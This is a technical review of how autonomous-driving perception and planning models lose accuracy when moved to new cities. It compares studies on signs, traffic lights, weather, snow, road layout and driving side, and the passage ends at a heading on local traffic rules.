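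The meanings of signs differ less between countries than their designs do. *TrafficSignBench* (2026) looked for equivalents in other countries of 34 signs from Russian traffic rules, which follow the Vienna Convention. On average, Vienna Convention countries had equivalents for 92% of the signs. The comparison ignored appearance and counted a combination of signs and road markings as an equivalent. A planner may therefore need few new rules for these signs, even where the recognition stage has to learn many new designs.

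### How well does sign recognition transfer?

For years, most public sign datasets covered a single country. *The Mapillary Traffic Sign Dataset for Detection and Classification* (Ertler, Mislej and colleagues, 2019) presents 100,000 street images from around the world and defines 313 sign classes. It puts signs with the same meaning but clearly different designs in separate classes. Only 82,724 of the 257,543 signs in the fully labelled images fitted one of these classes. Many of the rest were too small or unclear to identify, but 21,897 had a known design that the classes did not cover.

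Ertler and colleagues showed that worldwide data is a good starting point for training a sign detector. A detector trained first on their images and then on Chinese ones found Chinese signs with an average precision of 97.6, compared with 91.3 when the first stage used ordinary photographs. They didn't test transfer from one country to another without further training.

Zhao, Ma and colleagues (2024) tested zero-shot transfer in *TSCLIP*. They matched 46 common sign classes across ten datasets, trained models on signs from China and Slovenia, and tested them on the other eight datasets. ResNet50, a standard image classifier, averaged 52% accuracy. A version of CLIP, a model that had learned to match images with text from the web, averaged 77% after further training on the same signs.

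Two years later, a group with the same lead author repeated the exercise with far more data. Zhao, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Traffic Sign Recognition in Autonomous Driving*, gathered more than a million images in 454 classes. For each national dataset they tested on, they removed that dataset and all other images from its region, then trained on the rest. These are the percentages of signs that each model classified correctly:

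| Tested on | ResNet50, trained on China and Slovenia | CLIP-based, trained on China and Slovenia | ResNet50, trained on all other regions | CLIP, trained on all other regions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belgium | 74 | 79 | 95 | 96 |
| Germany | 60 | 87 | 95 | 94 |
| Iran | 68 | 89 | 91 | 94 |
| Russia | 57 | 81 | 93 | 94 |
| Turkey | 33 | 72 | 90 | 98 |
| United States | 21 | 54 | 91 | 95 |

Switching from ResNet50 to CLIP raised accuracy on American signs by 33 points, while training ResNet50 on more regions raised it by 70. The variety of the training data therefore seems to matter more than the type of model. The gains are approximate because the two studies used different class lists and may not have tested the same images, but those differences probably don't explain a 37-point gap.

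The high scores don't show that a model can recognise a design it has never seen, because removing American images still leaves yellow diamond signs from other countries in the training data. The 2026 dataset also includes images from many websites, and the scores would be too high if copies of some test images were listed under another region.

Rare signs are harder to classify, and a sign used only in a new city will probably be rare in any worldwide dataset. In a test with no region removed, ResNet50 classified 93% of all signs correctly but only 84% of those in the rarest classes. CLIP got 95% of all signs and 93% of the rarest, so learning from text helped most where there were few examples.

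All of these classification tests use images already cropped to the sign. A car has to find the sign first, and detection may transfer more easily than classification. *Multi-Modal Traffic Sign Detection with Semantic Attributes for Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes a detector that combines cameras and lidar and missed 0.49% of signs in data from more than 60 countries. The detector didn't have to identify the signs, and because the dataset spans all those countries, the result doesn't show how it would do in a country missing from its training data.

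### Traffic lights on the other side of the junction

Traffic lights look more alike across countries than signs do, but their position and lamp arrangement vary. The main lights are usually on the far side of the junction in the United States, but on the near side, close to the stop line, in Germany and France. Most countries stack the lamps vertically, but Japan and some American states, such as Texas, often place them side by side.

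A model trained on near-side lights could learn to stop just before the light. Suppose the light is 3 m beyond the stop line in the training city and 25 m beyond it in the new one. If the car still stops 3 m before the light, it will be 22 m past the line, inside the junction.

A model trained where traffic lights are on the near side of the junction might also respond to the wrong light where they are on the far side. In its training city, a light facing the car from beyond the junction often belongs to the next junction, so the model may learn to ignore it. A far-side light also looks smaller. With a focal length of 1,270 pixels and a camera 2 m behind the stop line, a lamp 30 cm wide is about 76 pixels wide in the image at 3 m beyond the line, and 14 pixels wide at 25 m beyond.

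A model moved from the United States to Germany may be unable to see a traffic light when its car is first in the queue. The near-side light may be too high or too far to the side for the front camera, and there may be no light on the far side of the junction. Nobody seems to have measured how many errors signal placement causes for moves in either direction.

Lights also differ in their sequence. German and British lights show red and amber together before green, while American ones go straight from red to green. *Traffic Light Recognition Using Deep Learning and Prior Maps for Autonomous Cars* (2019) used training data from 11 German cities and from San Diego. The San Diego labels have seven classes, such as "go left" and "warning", but none for red and amber together. A model needs several frames to recognise a flashing light, such as the yellow arrow at some American junctions, because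 in a single image the light looks either steady or switched off.

Few tests of traffic-light recognition have used different datasets for training and testing, and their results are hard to interpret. *Self-Driving Cars* (2019), a survey, reports that one detector's performance fell to 58.3% when its training data came from another dataset. In Varma and colleagues' tests in India, a model trained on Cityscapes scored 8 on traffic lights and 19 on signs, while a model trained on the local dataset, IDD, scored 38 and 60. Even the local model did poorly on lights, which fill few pixels in the training images.

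The BDD100K model scored exactly zero on lights, signs, pavements, walls and fences in India. A mismatch between the two datasets' labels is a likelier explanation for all five zeros than a complete failure to recognise these objects, so the zeros on lights and signs are weak evidence that American training data is useless there.

Traffic light positions can vary within a country too. Gautam and Kumar (2022), in *An Indian Roads Dataset for Supported and Suspended Traffic Lights Detection*, collected more than 3,000 images from New Delhi and Chandigarh to cover both supported and hanging lights.

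The car must also work out which light applies to its lane. *TLD-READY* (Polley, Pavlitska and colleagues, 2024) did this by reading the arrows painted on the road, and chose correctly 96% of the time on German data. The method needs no map, but it would probably do worse in a city where the arrows are worn away or missing.

### Do models that understand text help?

An open-vocabulary detector takes its class names as text, so an engineer can add "auto-rickshaw" to the list without collecting new images. A vision-language model can also answer questions about an image. In principle, both should reduce the problem of missing classes.

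So far, models used without local training have done badly. Grounding DINO, an open-vocabulary detector, had an mAP of 13 on Bengaluru's street cameras, while the best detector trained on IDD reached 46. The category names may explain some of the low score, if Grounding DINO had to separate hatchbacks from sedans or recognise a "tempo traveller" (an Indian minibus).

Signs show the same pattern. In the 2026 test by Zhao and colleagues, three models that combine images and text classified 7% to 14% of signs correctly when given only the names of the 454 classes. Adding descriptions of each sign's setting and rule raised this to between 10% and 18%. After training on sign images, all three exceeded 94%. Those models were several years old, though. CLIP did have one success without further training in the 2024 test, where it got 27% of American signs right, compared with 21% for the ResNet50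 trained on Chinese and Slovenian signs.

A model recognises signs much better when it can look them up in a catalogue than when it relies on what it already knows. *SignRAG* (Zhu, 2025) used a vision-language model to describe a sign in words, searched a database of official designs for the closest matches, and had a language model choose among them. The method needed no training on the task and identified 95.6% of clean reference images and 82.5% of signs in real road images. A company could adapt it to a new country by adding that country's designs to the database, but it would still misidentify about one sign in six on the road if accuracy stayed the same.

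Larger models are also better at describing signs that combine several instructions. In *SignReasoner* (2026), an 8-billion-parameter version of the vision-language model InternVL3 described 54% of complex signs correctly, and a 78-billion-parameter version described 68%.

A model may recognise an object without understanding the danger it poses. *BD-HazardVLM* (Al Maruf, Islam and colleagues, 2026) tested three small vision-language models on 500 road scenes from Bangladesh, asking them to choose the main hazard from 12 categories, such as a rickshaw or a bus blocking the view. The models chose correctly in 28% to 38% of scenes. They correctly judged whether a scene contained a hazard in 88% to 89% of cases, but always answering "yes" would have scored 89%.

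The best of the three models at judging severity identified none of the 58 most serious hazards as severe. The labels are partly a matter of opinion. Four students each labelled a quarter of the images, and two of them then reviewed them all. The benchmark also has no matching scenes from Europe or the United States, so the models might do almost as badly on roads that resemble their training data.

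## How much do climate, light and vegetation matter?

Familiar cars and signs can look different in another climate. Low sun causes glare in camera images, rain removes lidar points, and snow or leaves can hide lane markings and signs. These differences change a model's inputs but mostly not the correct outputs.

Most weather, light and vegetation conditions also occur in the training city, so the harm that bad weather does is a poor guide to the loss from moving to a new city. Suppose a detector misses 5% of cars on dry roads and 15% in rain. If it rains for 10% of driving time in the training city and 30% in the new one, the detector misses 6% of cars in the training city and 8% in the new one. Rain triples the miss rate, but moving to the wetter city adds only 2 percentage points. A lasting difference can do far more harm if the training data has no examples of it, as with snow for a model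 trained in Singapore.

### What changes in the recording

Latitude determines how high the sun climbs, which affects glare and shadows. According to *A novel method for predicting and mapping the presence of sun glare* (2018), glare can occur when the sun is within 25 degrees of the car's direction, both horizontally and vertically. On Boston's shortest day, the sun climbs only 24 degrees above the horizon, so it is low enough for glare from sunrise to sunset. In Singapore, it is that low for less than four hours a day, all year. At noon on Boston's shortest day, a car 1.5 m tall casts a shadow 3.3 m long in Boston and 0.7 m long in Singapore.

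A low sun can shine straight into the camera, or it can reflect off the road and overexpose the part of the image with the lane markings, as *Why Autonomous Vehicles Are Not Ready Yet* (2023) explains. Wet roads make these reflections worse. *Perception and Sensing for Autonomous Vehicles Under Adverse Weather Conditions* (2021), a survey, found very little research on how to handle strong light.

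Lidar supplies its own light, but water weakens the echo. *Robo3D* (2023) simulates wet ground by deleting every road point whose weakened echo would fall below the sensor's noise level. Dark objects can disappear from the data in the same way. *Benchmarking the Robustness of LiDAR-Camera Fusion for 3D Object Detection* (2022) shows a rainy-day example in which a black car has almost no points, while the white car beside it has a normal set.

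Raindrops also add false points to lidar scans. *Sunshine to Rainstorm* (2024) shows dense noise and missing points in Waymo's rainy scans. In simulated rain, *Lidar Light Scattering Augmentation (LISA)* (2021) found that missing points caused most of the missed detections.

Snow reflects much more light than most other surfaces, and snowbanks change the shape of the roadside. *One year in a forest* (2026) describes such seasonal changes as a bigger problem for lidar and radar than light or moderate rain and snowfall. Trees in leaf can block satellite positioning signals and create rapidly changing patches of light and shade.

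Leaves can also hide a sign from any sensor. A car travelling at 30 mph needs about 26 m to stop on a dry road, so if a branch hides a stop sign until the car is 15 m away, even a perfect detector detects the sign 11 m too late. This could happen all year in a tropical city, while many of Boston's trees are bare in winter.

### Changing the weather in simulation

*On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* varied cloud, rain, fog, and the sun's height and direction in the stop-sign simulations described earlier. Three settings for each and four levels of obstruction gave 972 combinations. The average confidence of five detectors, all trained on COCO's everyday photographs, had to reach 75% before the car came within its stopping distance of the sign. Of the weather settings, fog density and the sun's height affected detection most.

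The finding about the sun mostly concerns night, which every city has. The simulated sun was 57 degrees above the horizon, 23 degrees above it or 10 degrees below it, and the detectors disagreed most when it was below the horizon in dense fog. This is weak evidence that Boston's low winter sun would make a model trained in Singapore perform worse. Fog and haze are more plausible regional differences, but the simulator sets fog as a percentage, which is hard to match to the visibility in a real city.

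Obstruction could matter as much as weather. When an ambulance partly covered the sign in clear conditions, the detectors had near-zero confidence at the stopping distance and became confident only about 14 m from the sign. A tree partly covered the sign in another run, but heavy rain, fog and a low sun were also present, so that run doesn't isolate the tree's effect.

The test also used the dry-road stopping distance for rain. By the paper's formula, a car with a human driver needs about 51 m to stop on a wet road with poor grip, so the simulated results probably understate the danger of rain.

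Mallak and Maalouf (2026), in *Robustness Is a Function, Not a Number*, tested how well models steer when conditions change. They used VISTA, a simulator that builds its views from recordings of real roads. They counted a run as a success if the car drove for about seven seconds without leaving the road or otherwise ending the run early. The last column shows results for a model trained on rural roads on dry summer days, using image features from BLIP-2, a network already trained on images and text.

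| Change | Average drop in success across models | Drop with BLIP-2 features |
|---|---|---|
| Dry to rain | 7% | – |
| Summer to autumn | 10% | 3% |
| Summer to spring | 15% | 2% |
| Day to night | 31% | 8% |
| Countryside to city | 31% | 39% |

With BLIP-2 features, the model performed only slightly worse after a change of season or in darkness, but still much worse in the city. Many of the drops in performance from light and season may therefore come from training on too narrow a range of images. BLIP-2 took more than two seconds per decision, which is too slow for driving. DINO, a much faster network, gave almost the same benefit. The average success rate in changed conditions was 84% with DINO, 88.5% with BLIP-2, and 57% for a similar model without such features.

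Surprisingly, the BLIP-2 model did better in the city at night (85%) than by day (61%), and going from autumn to spring lowered success by 85% on average. Changing the season or time of day in VISTA means using a different recording, so differences between the recorded roads may partly explain these results.

### Rain on a test track and in Kirkland

On a test track, researchers can change real weather without changing the place. Jiang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Perception Characteristics Distance*, recorded a red car on a Virginia track that can produce artificial rain. They measured the farthest distance at which each detector could still reliably find the car and draw a box around it, averaged over stricter and looser definitions of "reliably".

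| Detector | Clear day | Rainy day | Rainy night | Rainy night with streetlights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deformable DETR | 105 m | 57 m | 4 m | 5 m |
| Grounding DINO | 93 m | 87 m | 30 m | 34 m |
| DyHead | 71 m | 66 m | 22 m | 37 m |
| YOLOX | 73 m | 52 m | 24 m | 32 m |
| GLIP | 60 m | 43 m | 37 m | 34 m |
| Average | 80 m | 61 m | 23 m | 29 m |

Heavy rain by day shortened the average range by 19 m, and night shortened it by another 38 m. The loss from daytime rain varied from 5 m for DyHead to 48 m for Deformable DETR. Jiang and colleagues didn't test a dry night, so darkness alone might cause less than the full 38 m loss.

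In the main test of lidar in real rain, Eskandar and colleagues trained detectors on Waymo's main dataset, which they treat as clear-weather data, and tested them on Waymo's rainy recordings from Kirkland, Washington. The lidars in both datasets have the same number of beams and vertical field of view. PV-RCNN's score fell from 71.2 to 55.5 for vehicles and from 67.7 to 22.2 for pedestrians. Eight of the nine detectors scored between 46 and 54 for cars in Kirkland, but the best pedestrian score was 31.

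Detectors trained in Kirkland did no better there overall, and did worse on pedestrians, so these drops are not transfer losses. Eskandar and colleagues conclude that training on more clear-weather data helps more than training on rainy data. But the training sets also differed in size. Kirkland's has 312,000 labelled cars and 21,000 labelled pedestrians, while the fifth of Waymo's data that the study used would have about 940,000 cars and 440,000 pedestrians, or roughly 20 times as many pedestrians.

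A fairer test is to train on the Kirkland and Waymo data together. This lowered PV-RCNN's scores slightly, to 54.2 for vehicles and 21.3 for pedestrians, so the rainy examples didn't help even alongside plenty of clear-weather ones. Eskandar and colleagues take this as a sign that objects are simply harder to recognise in rain, which fits with the missing lidar points. Deleting lidar beams during training, which had helped a lot with sparser lidars, made almost no difference.

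The Kirkland data differs from Waymo's main data in location as well as weather, since the main data comes from California and Arizona. Testing the same detectors in Kirkland on dry days would show how much of the drop came from rain.

### Snow and the seasons

Snow is the clearest example of a condition that some cities get every year and others never do. *SnowyLane* (Gamerdinger, Wetzel and colleagues, 2025) simulated German country roads in summer and under three depths of snow, the deepest of which hides both the lane markings and the asphalt. The table gives the accuracy of three lane detectors, which had to place each point of a lane line within 5 pixels.

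| Detector | Trained and tested in summer | Trained in summer, tested in heavy snow | Trained on snow, tested in heavy snow |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCNN | 0.92 | 0.04 | 0.75 |
| RESA | 0.92 | 0.04 | 0.74 |
| UFLD | 0.82 | 0.62 | 0.64 |

For SCNN and RESA, most of the drop in performance came from having no snow in their training data. UFLD did almost as well without snow in its training data as with it, perhaps because it relies more on the usual shape of a road than on visible lane markings.

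Gamerdinger and colleagues also tried locating the lane from the posts that line German country roads. Two camera detectors trained on summer data scored zero in heavy snow, but 0.73 and 0.74 after training on snow. A lidar detector, Voxel-RCNN, scored about the same with either kind of training (0.68 and 0.67). Snow seems to change a post's appearance much more than its shape. This method works only where roads have such posts.

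Lidar models can still fail in real snow. In *LiDAR-as-Camera for End-to-End Driving* (2022), Tampuu, Aidla and colleagues trained models to steer a car along Estonian rally tracks, using recordings from May to October. On a track the models had not trained on, a safety driver had to intervene about once every 4,000 m in November, but once every 226 to 425 m when the same track was covered in snow, or 9 to 18 times as often. Driving at night without snow reduced performance only slightly.

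This is close to a test of season alone, because the car, track and models stayed the same. But Tampuu and colleagues had no model trained in winter, so some of the extra interventions may be because snowy roads are harder for any model. The camera models steered off the road immediately, but a software error had swapped the colours in their input, so their result doesn't fairly measure the effect of snow.

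No driving test seems to change only the vegetation or only the height of the daytime sun. The KITScenes recordings, made in three German cities from summer to spring, could provide a vegetation test if they include the same streets with and without leaves.

### Giving Singapore's streets a Boston look

Another approach is to change how a whole city looks while keeping its streets the same. In *CityGen*, Qian, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained models on the Singapore scenes in nuScenes and tested them on the Boston scenes. They then trained other versions on synthetic images first, followed by the real Singapore ones. To make the synthetic images, they used a vision-language model to describe unlabelled pictures of Boston and an image generator to redraw the Singapore scenes to match the descriptions.

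The generator keeps each scene's lane lines, the 3D boxes of its road users, and the cameras' lenses and positions, so the redrawn streets still have Singapore's road layout, vehicle sizes and left-hand traffic. The buildings, plants, light, surfaces and signs can change.

As a control, Qian and colleagues also made synthetic images from descriptions of Singapore. In the table, segmentation means labelling the parts of a top-down map of the scene.

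| Training data | Detection (mAP) | Segmentation (mean IoU) | Planning (L2 error) | Planning (collision rate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore only | 10.2 | 43.5 | 1.045 m | 0.442% |
| Singapore and synthetic images in Singapore's style | 11.2 | 46.1 | 1.169 m | 0.436% |
| Singapore and synthetic images in Boston's style | 13.1 | 50.8 | 0.984 m | 0.350% |
| Full nuScenes, both cities | 16.5 | 76.0 | 0.871 m | 0.373% |

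Adding Boston-style images closed 46% of the gap to the full-data model in detection and 23% in segmentation, but some of that gain came from having extra images of any style. The difference in results between the two synthetic styles is a better measure of the effect of appearance. It equals 29% of the gap in detection and 15% in segmentation.

The planning scores are too erratic to support a similar estimate. The L2 error was higher with Singapore-style images than with no synthetic images, and the planner trained with Boston-style images had fewer collisions than the one trained on both cities.

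These shares may understate how much of the true transfer loss comes from appearance, because the generated images only imitate Boston. The gap also probably includes more than the effect of moving between cities, since the full-data model had more than twice as many real training samples (28,130 against 12,435) and may have trained on some of the Boston test scenes. But Boston's style includes its buildings and signs, so climate, light and vegetation can account for only part of the gain. Appearance as a whole probably explains at least a quarter of the detection loss.

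Colour may be a small part of the effect of climate, light and vegetation. *Rethinking Pre-Training and Augmentation for Zero-Shot Cross-City Object Detection* (Pham, Ho and colleagues, 2026) describes an entry in a contest to detect road users in images from traffic surveillance cameras. The test images included a city that was not in the training data. The best model scored 47.5 mAP with colour images, and a version that used only greyscale scored 46.6. A detector can evidently do nearly as well without colour, though this doesn't show how much a change in colour harms a model that relies on it.

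Similar appearance doesn't guarantee a good plan either. In an example from *Locating and Repairing Domain Shift in VLM Trajectory Planning* (2026), a planner trained in Boston failed on a Singapore scene that looked almost the same as a Boston scene it could handle.

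## How much do road layout and the side of the road matter?

A planner that detects every car and sign correctly can still fail in a new city if the roads have an unfamiliar shape. It learns from recordings of its training city how wide lanes usually are, how sharply turns bend and which side oncoming traffic passes on. Relying on these patterns elsewhere can put the car over a kerb or in the wrong lane.

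### How a planner learns a city's layout

Suppose every lane in the training data is 3.6 m wide, and the planner learns to keep the middle of the car 1.8 m from the centre line. A car 1.9 m wide then has 85 cm to spare on its outer side. At the same distance from the centre line in a 3 m lane, it has 25 cm to spare, so some drifts that were harmless in the wider lane would take it off the road.

A planner can also learn turn shapes that don't fit a city where traffic drives on the other side. The planners in *RoCA* sort human drivers' paths into groups for each command, such as "turn left". They pick a group, then predict a correction to its typical path. Where traffic drives on the right, a left turn crosses the oncoming lanes in a wide arc, but in Singapore, where traffic drives on the left, it follows the near kerb. If the learned arc has a radius of 12 m and the Singapore turn a radius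 of 6 m, the two quarter circles end 8.5 m apart, and the correction has to shift the endpoint by that distance.

Other features of a layout affect when and where the car has to act. If one lane change takes 60 m, crossing three lanes before a turn takes 180 m, so a planner used to narrow roads may start too late on a wide one. A slip road lets turning traffic leave before the junction, and a planner that has always turned at the junction may drive past the entrance. At a roundabout in a country that drives on the right, a car going left has to bear right first. Where kerbside parking is rare, a stationary car in the lane is usually waiting for a light, so a planner may learn to stop behind it, which would leave it waiting indefinitely behind a parked car in a street full of them.

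### Models that remember streets

Some models draw the lane lines, crossings and road edges around the car from its sensors instead of loading a stored map. Testing them should show how well a model handles new layouts, but the usual tests reuse many streets from the training data, so a model can recognise a street and reproduce its memorised map. *Localization Is All You Evaluate* (2023) found that 79% of the validation samples in nuScenes, and 45% of those in the American dataset Argoverse 2, lie within 5 m of a training sample.

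In one example, the map-building model MapTR drew a side road that wasn't visible to any of its cameras, while a version trained on other streets didn't draw it. Training a similar model, MapTRv2, on four times as many frames from the same nuScenes drives raised its score by up to 24.9 points on the usual split, but by at most 0.7 points on new streets.

*Uncertainty-Instructed Structure Injection for Generalizable HD Map Construction* (2025) compares models on the usual split, on new streets in the same cities, and on places left out of training. The last of the three models in the table is the paper's own. A predicted line counts as correct if its average distance from the labelled line is within a set limit, and the score averages the results for limits of 0.5, 1 and 1.5 m.

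| Dataset and model | Usual split | New streets, same cities | New cities or districts |
|---|---|---|---|
| nuScenes, MapTRv2 | 61.5 | 28.9 | 21.8 |
| nuScenes, StreamMapNet | 60.4 | 34.1 | 19.3 |
| nuScenes, UIGenMap | 64.8 | 39.8 | 23.6 |
| Argoverse 2, StreamMapNet | 61.5 | 58.3 | 42.3 |
| Argoverse 2, UIGenMap | 63.8 | 60.4 | 44.8 |

On nuScenes, 61% to 82% of the total drop already occurs on new streets in the cities where the models were trained. On Argoverse 2, that share is about 17%, and most of the drop occurs in new cities. Argoverse 2 covers about 17 square kilometres and nuScenes about 5, so a model trained on nuScenes has fewer streets to learn from about what roads generally look like.

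The last column doesn't measure the effect of driving side. For nuScenes, the models were trained on Boston and Singapore's One-North district and tested on two other Singapore districts, so their training data already included left-hand traffic. The Argoverse 2 cities are all American, so they all drive on the right. The new places may also be harder to map, and no model was trained in them for comparison. In *Localization Is All You Evaluate*, MapTRv2 scored 48.8 when Pittsburgh was the unseen city, 47.2 for Miami, and 40.5 for the other four cities together.

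Researchers have begun to test on streets that weren't used in training. *MapLightning* (2026), for example, defaults to a version of nuScenes whose training and test scenes share almost no streets. But most of the tests between Boston and Singapore described earlier don't control for this overlap. If *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving* used the standard validation scenes for Boston, most of them are probably on streets where SparseDrive had trained. The planner might do worse on Boston streets it hadn't trained on, which would make Singapore look less difficult by comparison.

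A reference model trained in the target city can have the same advantage. In top-down mapping of Boston, Qian and colleagues found a 32.5-point gap between a model trained only on Singapore and one trained on both cities. Some of that gap probably reflects knowledge of particular Boston streets, which a model trained on a different part of Boston would also lack.

### Planning with perfect perception

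*Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* tests layout most directly, because it leaves out perception. Wang and colleagues gave their planner the exact positions of nearby vehicles and up to 200 pieces of road within 100 m. The planner chose a small change in position and heading every tenth of a second. The researchers trained it to imitate human drivers in 3,200 nuPlan scenarios from one city, then tested it on 800 from another.

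NOMAD, the simulated practice method that took the Boston planner's success rate in Singapore to about 90%, needs the new city's map but no recordings of local drivers. A simulator places vehicles on the map and gives each one a goal, and copies of the planner drive all of them. A vehicle earns 1 point for reaching its goal and loses 0.75 for a collision or leaving the road. A further penalty keeps the planner close to the human driving style it learned in the first city.

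The table gives the percentage of test scenarios with each outcome. Failures in which the car both left the road and collided with something count in both rows.

| Outcome | Boston to Singapore, no practice | Boston to Singapore, after practice | Singapore to Boston, no practice | Singapore to Boston, after practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All failures | 57.7 | 7.7 | 63.3 | 13.6 |
| Failed and left the road | 36.0 | 0.9 | 26.9 | 2.4 |
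| Failed and collided | 3.9 | 0.7 | 11.2 | 2.6 |
| Only ran out of time | 20.5 | 6.5 | 33.3 | 9.7 |

Leaving the road was the most common failure in Singapore before practice and almost disappeared after it. In one example, two cars using the Boston planner drifted out of a narrow Singapore lane within 2.4 seconds.

In these figures, a scenario counts as a success if the car gets within 2 m of its goal in nine seconds. The simulator lets a car continue after it collides or leaves the road, so some successes may include collisions or off-road driving, and the figures are not a full safety record.

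Traffic could explain why collisions were more common in Boston. The distributions that Wang and colleagues fitted to the recordings imply an average of 0.81 vehicles per kilometre of lane in Boston, 0.85 in Pittsburgh and 0.45 in Singapore, so a car that strays out of its lane in Singapore is less likely to meet another one. The roads themselves are harder to compare, because the paper reports that the typical Singapore test scenario has about 10 km of lanes and 20 pedestrian crossings in 24 hectares but doesn't give the same measurements for Boston.

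### How much of the failure is due to the city?

Wang and colleagues see their results as evidence that much of the difference in how to drive in two cities comes from the cities' maps. But the rise of about 50 points in the success rate doesn't measure that difference, because the planner succeeded in only 55.8% of scenarios even when it was trained and tested in Boston, about the same as the locally trained planner in Singapore.

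The Boston planner does only 13 points worse in Singapore than a planner trained there, as calculated earlier, and the Singapore planner does about 19 points worse in Boston than one trained there. Most of the failures come from weak imitation of human driving. The training set contains only eight hours of driving, and the planner has no example of how to recover once a small mistake takes the car somewhere no human driver went.

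Comparing planners that have both practised would reduce this problem. Wang and colleagues let a Boston planner practise in Boston and then tested it in Singapore. It did better than the planner that had only imitated human drivers, but its success rate levelled off well below that of the planner that had practised on Singapore's map, so even a competent planner performs worse in a new city. They show the success rates as a curve and don't give exact figures.

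The comparison is imperfect because the Boston planner practised on recorded scenarios, while the Singapore planner practised on newly generated ones. All of nuPlan's Singapore scenarios also come from One-North, so the Singapore planner had practised in the district where it was tested. It may have learned both those specific streets and Singapore's general layout, as map-building models do. A test in Queenstown or Holland Village would help separate the two effects.

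A separate measure of how human the driving looks also points towards layout. With practice in Singapore, the planner's score for staying on the road and keeping a normal distance from the edge rose from about 0.55 to above 0.87. Its score for interactions with other vehicles hardly changed, and its score for speed, acceleration and steering fell from 0.51 to 0.42, so the planner mainly learned where it could drive. It's unclear how much of this was specific to Singapore, because the paper doesn't report how often the planner left the road at home.

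A planner that practises on a map also can't learn about things the map leaves out. The Singapore map doesn't mark kerbside parking, so the simulator rarely put parked cars where they would really be. In one test, the adapted planner drove so cautiously around a row of parked cars that it ran out of time. In another, a car that started in an unmapped area, such as a car park, turned towards the road and then left it again.

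### Does driving on the other side explain the loss?

To isolate the change from right-hand to left-hand traffic, Wang and colleagues mirrored the test scenarios, so that Singapore became a city with right-hand traffic but kept its lane widths, junction shapes and traffic. They did the same for Boston. These are the success rates:

| Planner trained in | At home | In the other city | In the other city, mirrored |
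|---|---|---|---|
| Boston | 55.8% | 42.3% | 44.0% |
| Singapore | 55.5% | 36.7% | 38.2% |

Mirroring recovered 1.7 of the 13 points lost in Singapore and 1.5 of the 19 lost in Boston. Both gains are about the size of the random error expected from 800 scenarios. If the test is valid, at least four fifths of the loss between these cities is unrelated to the side of the road.

Yet some failures clearly come from driving on the wrong side of the road. In a Boston scenario, a car using the Singapore planner drifted into the oncoming lane and hit another car head-on after 3.6 seconds. Three of the four cars collided and none reached its goal. The Boston planner caused a similar head-on collision in Singapore.

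Both results can be true because the test gives a planner little opportunity to make this mistake. Each car starts where a human driver was, on the correct side, and its goal is also on the correct side, less than ten seconds away. The typical Singapore scenario has only three vehicles, so a car can drive in the wrong lane for a few seconds without meeting another, and the scenario counts as a success if the car reaches its goal. A real car has to choose its side again after every junction, often in heavier traffic, so driving side probably matters more on the road than in this test.

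Another reason for doubt is that the score for human-like driving, which mirroring should have raised, fell slightly in Singapore (from 0.680 to 0.676) and more in Boston (from 0.659 to 0.628). The conversion may have made the input differ in some way from the planner's training data, which would hide part of the benefit.

Wang and colleagues also moved the Boston planner to Pittsburgh, where traffic drives on the right as well. Practice on Pittsburgh's map helped about as much as it had between Boston and Singapore. They correctly conclude that the method's benefit isn't limited to changes of driving side. The result doesn't show that Pittsburgh's layout differs from Boston's as much as Singapore's does, because practice mostly makes up for weak imitation and might have helped almost as much if the planner had stayed in Boston.

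### Mirroring camera images

For a model that steers directly from camera images, mirroring means flipping the images left to right. Mehraban, Glaser and colleagues tested this on highways in Queensland, Australia (*Saliency-Guided Domain Adaptation for Left-Hand Driving in Autonomous Steering*, 2025). They used PilotNet, a small network that turns a front-camera image into a steering angle, and ResNet, a deeper one. They trained each network on American recordings, either unchanged or flipped. They then trained some versions further on Australian images, drawn from a set of 30,000 that covered about five hours of driving.

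The errors below are mean squared errors, so 343.59 corresponds to a typical error of about 19 degrees and 4.17 to about 2 degrees. The last column shows how much of PilotNet's attention went to the areas left and right of its lane. Attention here means how much each part of the image influenced the model's output.

| Training data | PilotNet error | ResNet error | PilotNet attention, left / right |
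|---|---|---|---|
| American | 343.59 | 359.57 | 25% / 33% |
| Flipped American | 930.03 | 824.27 | 75% / 4% |
| American, then Australian | 4.17 | 4.18 | 41% / 10% |
| Flipped American, then Australian | 3.51 | 3.88 | 53% / 19% |

On its own, flipping the images moved PilotNet's attention to the left side of the road but nearly tripled its error. Mehraban and colleagues attribute the increase to signs, text and other features that look wrong when mirrored. That explanation is weak for this test because they shrank every image to 200 by 66 pixels, too small for most text to be legible.

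A simpler explanation is that the networks may have been trained on flipped images without reversed steering angles. Flipping an image turns a left bend into a right bend, so the sign of the steering angle has to change too. The paper describes flipping the images but doesn't mention reversing the angles. Without that step, the networks would have learned to steer away from each bend, which is consistent with the negative correlations between their predictions and the true angles (−0.47 for PilotNet and −0.55 for ResNet). If this is what happened, we can learn little from the result about driving on the left.

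The large improvement from further training on Australian data doesn't measure the effect of driving side alone either, because that training also let the networks adjust to a different camera, a different car and roads with only gentle curves. On such roads, a network could get a low error by steering almost straight all the time. Even the best version of PilotNet followed the true steering angles only loosely, with a correlation of 0.44.

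The last two rows of the table are the most useful comparison because both versions had the same Australian training. Starting from flipped images lowered the error by 16% for PilotNet and 7% for ResNet. Early training on left-hand lanes may therefore help a little, though differences of this size could also be chance variation between training runs.

Flipping images causes problems for a model that has to read text, because it reverses the digits on speed limit signs and the words on American signs. A developer can avoid this by mirroring the scene after the detection stage has turned it into boxes and lines, the form Wang and colleagues used. Even then, mirrored Boston roads keep Boston's lane widths and junction shapes. Driving habits don't always mirror correctly either. A planner that has learned to turn right on red in Boston would turn left on red in Singapore, whether or not the law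 there allows it.

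## How do local traffic rules change the correct decision?

At a red light in Albany, New York, a car may turn right once it has stopped and the way is clear. At an identical junction in New York City, it has to wait for green. This is called concept shift, because the correct decision changes even though the scene is the same. Snow or an unfamiliar bus only makes the correct decision harder to find. More recordings from Albany wouldn't help a model learn New York City's rule. If Albany drivers turn at 80% of clear red lights, ten times as many recordings would only give a more precise estimate of that 80%.

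GPS shows which city the car is in, but a model trained in one city has had no examples of the correct decision changing from one city to another. The new rule has to come from local recordings, the text of the law or an engineer.

### Rules that differ between places

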